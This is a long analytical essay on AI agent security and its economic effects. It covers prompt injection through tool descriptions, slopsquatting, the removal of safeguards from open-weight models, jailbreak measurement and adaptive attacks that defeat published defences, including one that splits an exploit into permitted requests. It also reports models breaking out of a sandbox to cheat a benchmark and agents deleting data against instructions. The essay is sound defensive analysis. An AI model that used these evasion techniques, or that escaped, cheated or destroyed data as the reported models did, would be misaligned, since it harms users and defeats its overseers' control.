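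Ordinary software can prevent this before the model sees anything. The search system checks who is logged in and returns only files that person could already open. The spreadsheet never enters the model's input, so no prompt can extract it. Permissions can limit the assistant's actions in the same way. If it queries a database with the manager's permissions, it can't retrieve more than the manager could, but if it uses a master account, any user who manipulates it gets that account's access.

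These checks work only if the data stays separate until it is checked. A model fine-tuned on all the company's files has salaries in its parameters, and parameters have no per-user permissions. A summary of restricted files also needs the restrictions of every file it draws on. And the checks can only enforce the permissions a company has set. Staff may have access to a sensitive folder that none of them knows about, and an assistant can find it in seconds.

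### Model files, plug-ins and tool descriptions

Some model file formats can include code that runs when someone loads the file, so opening a stranger's model can be as dangerous as running a stranger's program. Other formats store only numbers, which removes this danger, though the model may still contain a backdoor.

A plug-in carries the risks of any other program, and its description adds another. An agent reads the descriptions of its tools to decide which one to use. A supplier who hides an instruction in a description therefore injects it into every session where the tool is available, even if the agent never uses the tool. The supplier can also add the instruction in an update, after the customer has reviewed the original description.

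The main defence is to approve one version of each component, record its hash, and reject any other version until someone has reviewed it. The hash should come from a source that an attacker who tampers with the component can't also change. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, detected an attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). The models had broken out of a test sandbox and were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). An intruder with a different aim could try to replace both a model file and the hash published beside it.

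### Packages that don't exist

Programmers routinely install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model writing code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist, because the name is a plausible continuation. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone registers that name and uploads malicious code, which the next developer or agent to follow the same suggestion then installs.

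Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models name packages that don't exist by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the answers against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, with the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%. The gap between open and commercial models therefore seems to have closed among leading models, though smaller open models may still do worse.

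The rate for commercial models has barely improved. The true rate may be slightly worse than measured, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them. On the other hand, Churilov didn't test agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four AI companies at once. So far, few people seem to be trying. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Nearly all the other names would just have given the developer an error message. The low number of registrations reflects a lack of interest more than any real obstacle, since registration is free and Churilov estimates that a similar search for invented names would cost about $1,160. The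 models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists does not show that it is safe, because an attacker may have registered the wrong name that a model suggested. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names suggested by small coding models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov's figure of about 1% is much lower partly because it excludes names that were already taken when the model suggested them.

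A company can instead set its installation software to accept only packages on a reviewed list. This blocks a package whose name a model invented, even if an attacker has registered that name. But an agent that needs a new package has to wait for someone to review it.

### Removing safeguards from open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo its refusal training with brief fine-tuning and run it without the provider's safety classifiers. The provider can't see what the user asks or suspend an account. It also can't revoke or update the copies, which is one of Amodei's main objections to releasing the weights of very capable models.

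The best recent example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

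*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in one of Anthropic's tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, managed 56. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, while a joint report by two US congressional committee chairs (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) puts it at a few thousand dollars.

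Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and later training can bring it out again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

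The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A second technique, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous topics, helped with that problem. No combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied dangerous information in the prompt.

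Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs only about $50. They tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of viruses, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

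The cost of undoing a filter should rise with the size of the model. If 305 million tokens were also enough for a model 100 times as large as the one O'Brien and colleagues used, the computing would cost about $5,000. Such a model might need more tokens, but the cost would probably still be small for an organised group.

Finding the right data may be the more serious obstacle for an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the attacker already has a suitable collection of the missing text, but an amateur may not know which biology papers matter. Filtering seems less promising against cyberattacks, because programmers need to understand software flaws to avoid them, and a model trained without that information would be worse at ordinary coding.

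### What a company takes on with an open-weight model

A company that runs an open-weight model itself gains control over its data and takes over several of the provider's jobs.

| | Closed model run by its provider | Open-weight model on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | Passes through the provider's systems | Can stay within the company's systems |
| Withdrawal or changes | The provider can change the model, its price or who may use it | The company can keep using the same copy |
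| Protection against misuse | The provider can run classifiers and suspend accounts | The company has to supply its own |
| Newly discovered flaws | The provider can fix the model for everyone | The company has to find out, then retrain or replace its copy |
| Training history | Mostly secret, but the customer has a contract with the provider | Often unknown, and there may be no contract with the developer |

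Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told Congress that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid any.

### The dispute over Chinese models

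The House report, which the Republican chairs of two committees published on 20 November 2026, examined Airbnb, DoorDash and other companies. The chairs accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, and they base their case against Chinese models mainly on other risks.

One concern is dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one built into a larger system could take six months. The chairs compare this with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. They say a model is harder to trace than equipment because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Research on backdoors makes this plausible, but it isn't evidence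 that any particular Chinese developer has hidden something in a model. Part of the report is classified, so outsiders can't assess all of the chairs' evidence.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want records of which models a product contains and a national effort to build American open-weight models. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

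Defenders of open models had made their case before the report appeared. In August the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies. An open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), offered a more substantial defence. The letter followed reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, but it doesn't mention China directly. None of the first 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Microsoft, sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counts 32 signatories, including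 OpenAI, which does sell such access.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The suspension of Fable 5 in June supports the second argument, since every customer lost access within hours, while a company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working.

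The first argument is harder to assess. Attackers and defenders can both use GLM-5.3, but an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find and fix many. Lambert (2026) revisited the issue in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious software flaws became known in October. He took the strain on security teams as a sign that "the system" was working, because more people were finding and fixing flaws, but he expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

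Restricting which models American companies such as Airbnb may use would do little to stop criminals, who can download the same models. It would not have prevented the attack the chairs cite, in which, according to public reports, someone breached several South Korean banks with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Such a rule could reduce dependence and the danger of hidden behaviour, but its benefit depends on how the model is used. A backdoored model that only summarises support calls, with no tools or network access, can do limited damage, but the same model could do far more if it wrote control software for a power company. This is a good reason to prefer the chairs' restrictions on sensitive uses to a general ban. Other companies can reduce both risks by limiting what the model can access and by testing a replacement before they need one.

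## Why security is cited as an obstacle to replacing human workers

A company that limits what a model can access also limits which jobs it can do. An accounts clerk needs the payment system, and a paralegal needs clients' files. An agent that replaces either worker needs the same access, and an attacker who fools the agent can misuse that access. Many writers use some version of this reasoning to explain why agents will struggle to replace people, but few set out the whole argument. The reasoning is also less common in studies of automation than in writing about computer security.

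### Who makes the argument

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They say a major barrier to useful agents is the "capability-reliability gap", in which systems that do well in tests still fail too often in real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor see a milder form of the same problem in booking travel and customer service.

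None of that requires an attacker, and their essay treats security mostly as a source of remedies such as least privilege. But they do make the point about labour that the security argument depends on, which is that having a person approve every action "greatly diminishes the benefits of automation". The reviewer then starts approving actions without checking them, or a competitor with a less safe system wins.

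In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan focus mainly on attackers. They argue that agents have to read sources outsiders control, because the useful information is there. They conclude that an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent can't verify what it reads, a smart and secure one has to check everything slowly, and a fast and secure one has deliberately limited abilities.

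In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan use a drive-through restaurant as an example. They would train the AI narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager. Such an AI could replace the person who takes the orders, but not the manager. They don't estimate how many jobs like the manager's would remain.

Others treat gullibility as a limit on autonomy. An October 2024 Hacker News comment, evidently by Willison because it links to his blog as the commenter's own, said that gullibility "dramatically limits" how useful language models are for autonomous action. In Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (2025), Steve Newman calls it "yet another reason" why agents aren't ready for open-ended work in the real world. The most direct statement about jobs is in a practitioner's blog post, manveerc's *The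 Prompt Injection Problem* (2026), which says that agents that need human review for irreversible actions "don't replace humans" but augment them.

Studies of automation tend to list barriers other than security. UK AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) summarises interviews with experts about what stops AI from automating most cognitive work. It lists trouble with long tasks, messy environments and work that is hard to check, as well as unreliability, poor adaptability and a lack of original insight. It does not list vulnerability to attack, and neither does the abstract of the full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), people who expect slow change point to brittleness, hallucinations and the difficulty of reorganising companies.

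UK AISI was studying what AI systems can do, which partly explains the omission. An agent could have every skill a job requires and still be too easy to fool. As models improve at long tasks and original work, security could become a larger share of what holds them back. In *Agentic Security*, Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, claims that the bottleneck for adoption "has shifted from capability to security". Dai presents this as an investment thesis, so the claim needs more support than Dai's word.

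### The argument in five steps

Put together, the published versions give an argument like this:

1. To replace a worker, an agent needs the access that the worker had.
2. If the agent also reads material from outsiders, an attacker can try to use that access.
3. Every copy of the agent has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on many.
4. Attackers can retry cheaply until something works.
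5. People can supervise the agent to contain the risk, but this uses up the labour that the company hoped to save.

The first step holds for a whole job but not for every task in it. A clerk may read invoices, answer suppliers and make payments because it is convenient for one person to do all three. A company can give these tasks to separate agents with separate permissions, or automate two and leave the third to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about truck drivers, who also inspect their vehicles, guard freight and handle paperwork. AI may therefore take over much of a job long before any agent could safely do all of it.

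The second step extends Willison's conditions for data theft to other kinds of harm. Agents differ most clearly from people in the third and fourth steps. The company Evoke Security (2025) points out that a person who receives one strange request after another will eventually become suspicious or stop listening. An attacker who tests attacks privately avoids this, because the victim sees only the version that worked.

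The fifth step is the weakest because it depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to process an invoice. If a reviewer can check the agent's work in 30 seconds, one reviewer can do the work of ten clerks. If the reviewer has to open the order and confirm the bank account, which takes four minutes, the company saves only a fifth of the labour. manveerc's distinction between replacing and augmenting workers can therefore mislead, because an agent that augments one reviewer may also replace nine colleagues.

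Christian Catalini, an MIT researcher, expects checking work to become more expensive than automating it. In his model, described by MIT Sloan, the cost of automation falls quickly while the cost of human verification barely changes, so agents do work faster than people can audit it. But a company doesn't have to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor call that an extreme form of oversight and suggest audits, monitoring, automatic stops and reversible actions instead. These save more labour but may catch an attack only after it has happened.

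### A fleet of 500 agents

Suppose an agent processes invoices and reads 1,000 items from outside the company each day. One item in 1,000 is hostile, and 1% of hostile items succeed. For N agents that each read m items a day, with a hostile share h and a success rate s, the expected number of compromises per day is

N × m × h × s.

For one agent, the rate is 1 × 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01 compromises a day, or one every 100 days. For 500 agents, it is five a day.

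| Success rate of hostile items | One agent | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | One every 20 days | 25 a day |
| 1% | One every 100 days | 5 a day |
| 0.1% | One every 1,000 days | One every 2 days |
| 0.01% | One every 10,000 days | One every 20 days |

The first row shows why Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade. For the company to average one compromise a year across its fleet, only about 1 in 180,000 attacks could succeed.

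The 1% rate is within the range that skilled attackers achieved against leading models in late 2025, but the hostile share is an assumption and would probably rise as companies gave agents more valuable access. Newman suggested in 2025 that criminals had shown little interest in attacking agents because few people used them and attacking them was not very profitable.

Narrower permissions limit what attackers can do with a compromised agent. If only 25 of the 500 agents can make payments, and they read the same mix of items as the others, attackers compromise one of them about once every four days. Between them, the other 475 are still compromised nearly five times a day, but attackers can't use them to move money directly.

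Whether the fleet is worth running depends on what each compromise costs. Suppose each agent saves £1,000 a day. Its expected daily loss is 0.01 times the average cost of a compromise, so it pays for itself as long as that cost is below £100,000. Cutting the attack success rate to 0.1% raises the limit to £1 million. A cap on payments could instead reduce the average cost. The number of agents doesn't affect the limit, because savings and expected losses both grow in proportion to it.

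The number of agents still affects how bad the worst day can be. If the compromises were independent, 20 or more would occur on the same day less than once in a million days. But an attacker who finds a text that works on half the copies could send it to all 500 and compromise 250 at once. If that happened once every 50 days, the average would still be five a day. At £20,000 each, the company would lose £5 million in one day instead of £100,000, which could ruin it even if it could have afforded the steady losses.

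### People are fooled too

The formula that gives five compromises a day for 500 agents also applies to people. If a clerk handles 100 items a day, the company needs 5,000 clerks to do the same work. If those clerks also fell for 1% of hostile messages, they too would cause five compromises a day. Security is therefore a reason to keep people only if attacks succeed more often against agents, each compromise of an agent costs more, or agents' failures happen together.

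Schneier and Raghavan describe current models as "far more gullible than people". People have instincts about what is normal, remember who has treated them well or badly, and get procedures for unusual cases from their employers. They also tend to stop when something seems wrong. A fast-food worker would laugh at an order for 18,000 cups of water, but such an order reportedly crashed a Taco Bell ordering system.

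These examples are persuasive, but they don't measure how much people and language models differ in how easily they are fooled. Schneier and Raghavan also describe a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees. Criminals tailor their attacks to the target, so a hidden instruction that works on an agent may fail on a clerk, and the reverse may be true of an emotional plea.

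Many employers measure how often staff click on simulated phishing emails, but those rates aren't directly comparable with success rates for prompt injection. Someone who clicks may still refuse to enter a password, while an injection test usually counts a completed action. The simulated email may also be much easier or harder to recognise than the text in the injection test. A fair comparison would give clerks and AI agents the same job, let attackers prepare separately for each, and count the harmful payments made per 1,000 hostile messages.

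Copies of a language model tend to make the same mistakes, more so than human workers do. Schneier and Raghavan say that reliable systems can't rest on unreliable foundations, but a reader of Schneier's blog replied that shops, hospitals and governments already rely on fallible people. They can do so partly because people make different mistakes. If two clerks each miss 1% of fraudulent invoices independently, only 0.01% will get past both. Two copies of one model may miss almost the same invoices, so the second check adds little. Using a different model for the second check would help more, but attacks that work on one model often work on others.

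A clerk who has fallen for a scam may be more careful afterward, and colleagues may learn from the story. A deployed model doesn't normally learn from an attack, so all copies remain vulnerable to it. But the developer can update every copy at once, while a manager with 5,000 clerks has to train each of them, and some will forget or leave. This advantage is smaller if the update only blocks the method used in that attack.

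It is harder to hold an AI agent accountable than a human worker. A manager can question a clerk, discipline them for ignoring a procedure, and call the police if they helped a thief. An agent can't bear any of these consequences, so responsibility falls on the company that deployed it, the firm that built it or the developer of the model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for security. This is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't settle who compensates a customer whose records are stolen.

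Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies neglect safety when other people suffer the harm, and that market pressure works best when the harm is easy to trace. It is much easier to trace a crash to a car than to attribute harm to social media. Data theft through prompt injection may leave no visible trace, so a company could keep using an agent that leaks data because nobody connects the agent with the fraud that follows.

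Insurance could spread the losses, but it works best when claims are independent. An insurer that covers thousands of companies can expect a fairly steady number of mistakes by their clerks. If those companies all use the same model, a single attack could lead to claims from many of them in the same week. The insurer would need larger reserves, and might raise prices, cap payouts or require approval for large payments.

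### What companies say and what they do

There is good evidence that people who work on agents see security as a barrier. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on securing AI agents and said in its request that security problems "hinder adoption today" (NIST, 2026). In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute counted over 80 substantive replies. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that commenters "widely agreed" that security concerns were a barrier to adoption. The academic survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also calls security "a primary barrier".

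People who answer a government request about agent security are likely to think the subject is important, and this request stated the conclusion before they agreed with it. Their agreement doesn't show how security compares with other obstacles, such as cost, poor performance or the difficulty of reorganising work, or identify companies that would have replaced staff if their agents had been more secure.

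NIST defines the problem broadly, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Its definition covers prompt injection and poisoned models, but also agents that do damage with no attacker involved. Mahmood (2026) uses a similarly broad definition in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He says that security fears are delaying adoption, above all in US government agencies. He cites NIST as saying that such fears hinder adoption in those agencies, but in its request NIST made the point about adoption in general.

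Mahmood's two examples of harm in the private sector involved no attacker. In July 2025, an agent at the startup Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Another agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's AI lab, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Both cases are good reasons to limit an agent's permissions, but they are evidence of unreliability rather than of vulnerability to attack.

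He does give one hostile case, a second-hand report that a lone researcher planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 through text in public code repositories. If the report is accurate, an outsider has already poisoned a near-frontier model, but it doesn't show that the attack stopped any company from using one.

Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) distinguishes accidental misbehaviour from attacks. But a company worried about either will probably narrow the model's permissions and require more approvals, so an outsider can't tell from these limits which concern led to them.

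Clients would reject some AI work for reasons that have little to do with security. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects. In its 2025 results, graders recorded corrupt files, missing parts and poor-quality work, according to the trade publication HR Leader.

Companies often seem to deploy language models despite known flaws. Dai cites a McKinsey survey from November 2025 in which 88% of organisations reported regular AI use, up from 78% a year earlier. Regular use could mean that one team has a chatbot, so the survey is weak evidence about agents or lost jobs. Dai also reports that the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, which is better evidence that people were giving agents more independence.

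Some agents operate independently with very little protection. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a researcher had found hundreds of servers for the agent program OpenClaw exposed online. An intruder who controlled one could change what its owner saw. *Enterprise AI agents remain dangerously vulnerable to simple text based attacks* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee, which found that only 24.4% of organisations could fully see which of their agents were communicating with each other, and that more than half of agents ran without security oversight or logging. Gravitee sells tools for managing such systems, so the exact figures deserve caution, but the OpenClaw reports also suggest that protection is weak.

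CNAS's *Agent Security RFI* (2026) warned that adoption could either stall through excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach. Both may be happening at once, since a government department that handles secrets can wait, while a startup may accept a risk that its customers can't see.

Earlier technologies also spread before they were secure. Max Corbridge, who runs the security firm Secure Agentics, compares agents with the early web in SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026). Newman compares them with Windows 95, which let any program change any file. Microsoft could not fix that design without breaking thousands of programs, and moving users to a safer one took until the 2000s. Millions of people used Windows 95 anyway. But people still operated it, so its success doesn't show that companies would let insecure tools run without staff.

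The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest case of a security concern stopping AI from working. A company that had replaced its staff with that model would have needed a substitute within hours. But the suspension involved a government order about misuse, so it is better evidence of the risk of depending on one supplier than of the effect of attacks on agents.

### Which jobs are most exposed

A job's exposure to attack depends on what the agent doing it reads, what it can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. The difficulty of the work is a poor guide, since an agent could do advanced analysis in isolation more safely than it could pay a routine bill. The ratings below apply these three criteria to typical versions of each job.

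| Work | Material from outsiders | Access and actions | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers | Invoices and emails | Bank details, payments | High |
| Legal work | Opponents' documents, clients' emails | Confidential files, messages and filings | High |
| Checking outsiders' code | The code itself | The computer that runs the agent | High without a strong sandbox |
| Customer service | Customers' messages | One customer's records, small refunds | Moderate |
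| Translation and copywriting | Source texts | A draft that a person receives | Low |
| Analysing internal figures | Little or none | Business data, a report | Low |

Legal work is especially exposed because opposing parties supply much of what a lawyer reads and have a reason to influence the result. LLRX's *Prompt Injection* (2026) warns lawyers that current safeguards can't reliably eliminate the risk when an agent reads untrusted content, has confidential information and can act outside the firm. Lawyers have learned to deal with invented citations by checking them, but those checks won't reveal an injection that copied a client's file and left the citations correct.

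Researchers at the AI Now Institute asked agents to inspect untrusted code for flaws, and showed that instructions planted in the code could make an agent run an attacker's commands. They urge governments and others to reconsider using such agents for cyber defence, particularly in national security and critical infrastructure. A well-isolated agent could still inspect the code, but it could not apply the fixes to live systems, so someone else would have to do that.

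In customer service, the security risk depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can see only the caller's own account and issue refunds of up to £20 exposes the company to small losses. If it can also search every account and change bank details, it belongs with the high-exposure jobs. Airbnb's heavy use of AI with guests and hosts suggests that companies can automate much of this work before anyone solves prompt injection.

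Weak AI security is likely to give workers at the low end of the table little protection from replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that copywriters and translators had already suffered substantial job losses. A translation model doesn't need access to a bank account or mailbox, and a customer who receives a bad translation can ask for another.

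## Whether defences are gaining on attacks

If developers improve defences faster than attackers improve attacks, companies will be able to give agents more access and more of the work people do now. Developers have clearly made some attacks harder, but it is less clear that they are gaining overall, partly because researchers measure progress in several ways and each misses a lot.

### How to measure progress

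UK AISI records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This measure is easy to understand, and it accounts for attackers who change their approach when something fails. But it depends on who the experts are and which attacks they already know. Davies, whose team does the work, calls it a "pretty rough metric". It also measures only the time needed to find a jailbreak, and once someone publishes one, the next attacker can copy it in minutes.

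The success rate after a set number of tries allows a fairer comparison, because every model can face the same attacks, but the result depends on which attacks testers choose. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with attacks that continued over a conversation. Single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Over a conversation, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages, so testers can't correct for the difference with a simple multiplier.

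A third measure is the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models in July. The institute combined known techniques into about 1,500 attacks and counted one as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

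Those figures cover payments for using the models, but not the attacker's time or the risk of losing an account. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to each refusal, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, so a skilled attacker might pay less. Attackers can also split the cost, so if a hundred people share one $14,000 jailbreak, each pays $140.

Finally, researchers can measure how long a developer takes to fix a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. The delay before a company hears of a jailbreak may therefore matter more than the time it takes to fix it. A quick fix may also block only the reported version of the jailbreak.

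None of these measures includes the harmless requests that a defence blocks. A developer could improve its results on all of them by refusing far more requests, so a better score is clear progress only if the defence has not also blocked more harmless requests.

### UK AISI's break times

The best-known evidence of progress comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published in December. AISI's experts attacked two leading models, released six months apart, to get help with biological misuse. The time they needed rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. They still found universal jailbreaks for both models, as they had for every other system they tested.

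The table shows that result alongside two from 2026. CNAS reports the GPT-5.5 result, and the Fable 5 results come from a UK AISI statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

| Reported | Model | Time | What UK AISI achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed earlier model | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse, 98% success |
| December 2025 | Unnamed later model | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse, 89% success |
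| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Within 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks by an agent |

The 40-fold rise is real progress, but part of it arose because the experts broke the earlier model with a public attack they already knew, while the later model required a new and more complex one. A developer that blocks every published jailbreak can raise the time needed to break a model from minutes to hours without making new jailbreaks any harder to find.

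Luck also affects these times. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching. Two searches on equally robust models would then differ by a factor of r or more, in one direction or the other, with probability

2 / (1 + r).

A 42-fold difference would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the December result. A tenfold difference would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The difference between six and seven hours is too small to be meaningful.

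The result for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that progress stopped. GPT-5.5 may come from a different company than the two unnamed models, and its safeguards may be stronger in some subjects than in others. Attack methods had changed too, since UK AISI had published its automated attack on closed models in February 2026. If the experts used better tools and still needed about six hours, defences may have improved at roughly the same rate as attacks. If they didn't use those tools, or attacked a less protected subject, the six-hour figure wouldn't support that conclusion.

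For two years, Davies has seen his team develop more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, and he thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" where attackers are determined. If this continues, the time needed to break a model's defences could stay level for years while the skill required kept rising. That would still be useful, because fewer people could carry out an attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would have taken far longer than its experts to develop the seven-hour attack.

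### Two accounts of Fable 5

Anthropic and UK AISI seem to disagree about how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that a public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had a working jailbreak within hours.

Anthropic and UK AISI can both be right because they were describing different achievements. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, and its test tasks included building ransomware and breaking into a target system. UK AISI's first jailbreak got the model to answer individual questions about topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get an agent through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The jailbreak may have covered many questions, but it didn't work for long enough to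 meet Anthropic's definition.

The bounty programme was also a weaker test than its size suggests. In about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours, two participants succeeded on one task each, but they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A private programme on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block or automate their attacks through the programming interface, whereas UK AISI used automated methods.

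Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. When UK AISI wrote its statement, the classifiers had done so if only a complete task counts as a breach, but they had failed on the first day if a single answer counts. UK AISI was still modifying its attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period.

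Later tests suggest that attackers will find ways to avoid the safeguards as well as break them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model and never got a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the firm obtained one by splitting the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow and having a less capable model do the crucial parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, that help added little risk, but a classifier that checks only one harmless part of a project still can't detect what the whole project is for.

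These tests all predate the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Published defences often look much stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 defences. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the 12.

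Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are two defences that aim to keep the model focused on what the user wants. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any text from outsiders. As few as 1% of the fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them, but more than 95% of attacks succeeded when Nasr and colleagues used an automated search that improved its attacks based on the results. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Reminding the agent of that task did not help, because the attack relied on the agent trying to complete it.

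The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario. The fixed attacks had failed in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues blame two habits for the original results. Many researchers test a defence on a published collection of old attacks that were not designed to beat it. Others use a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power. Either test can show that a defence stops attacks that are not tailored to it, but real attackers can study a defence before they choose an attack. A researcher who has just built a defence also has little incentive to spend months trying to break it.

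For years, simple variants of known attacks broke image-classifier defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image-classifier defences were a decade ago.

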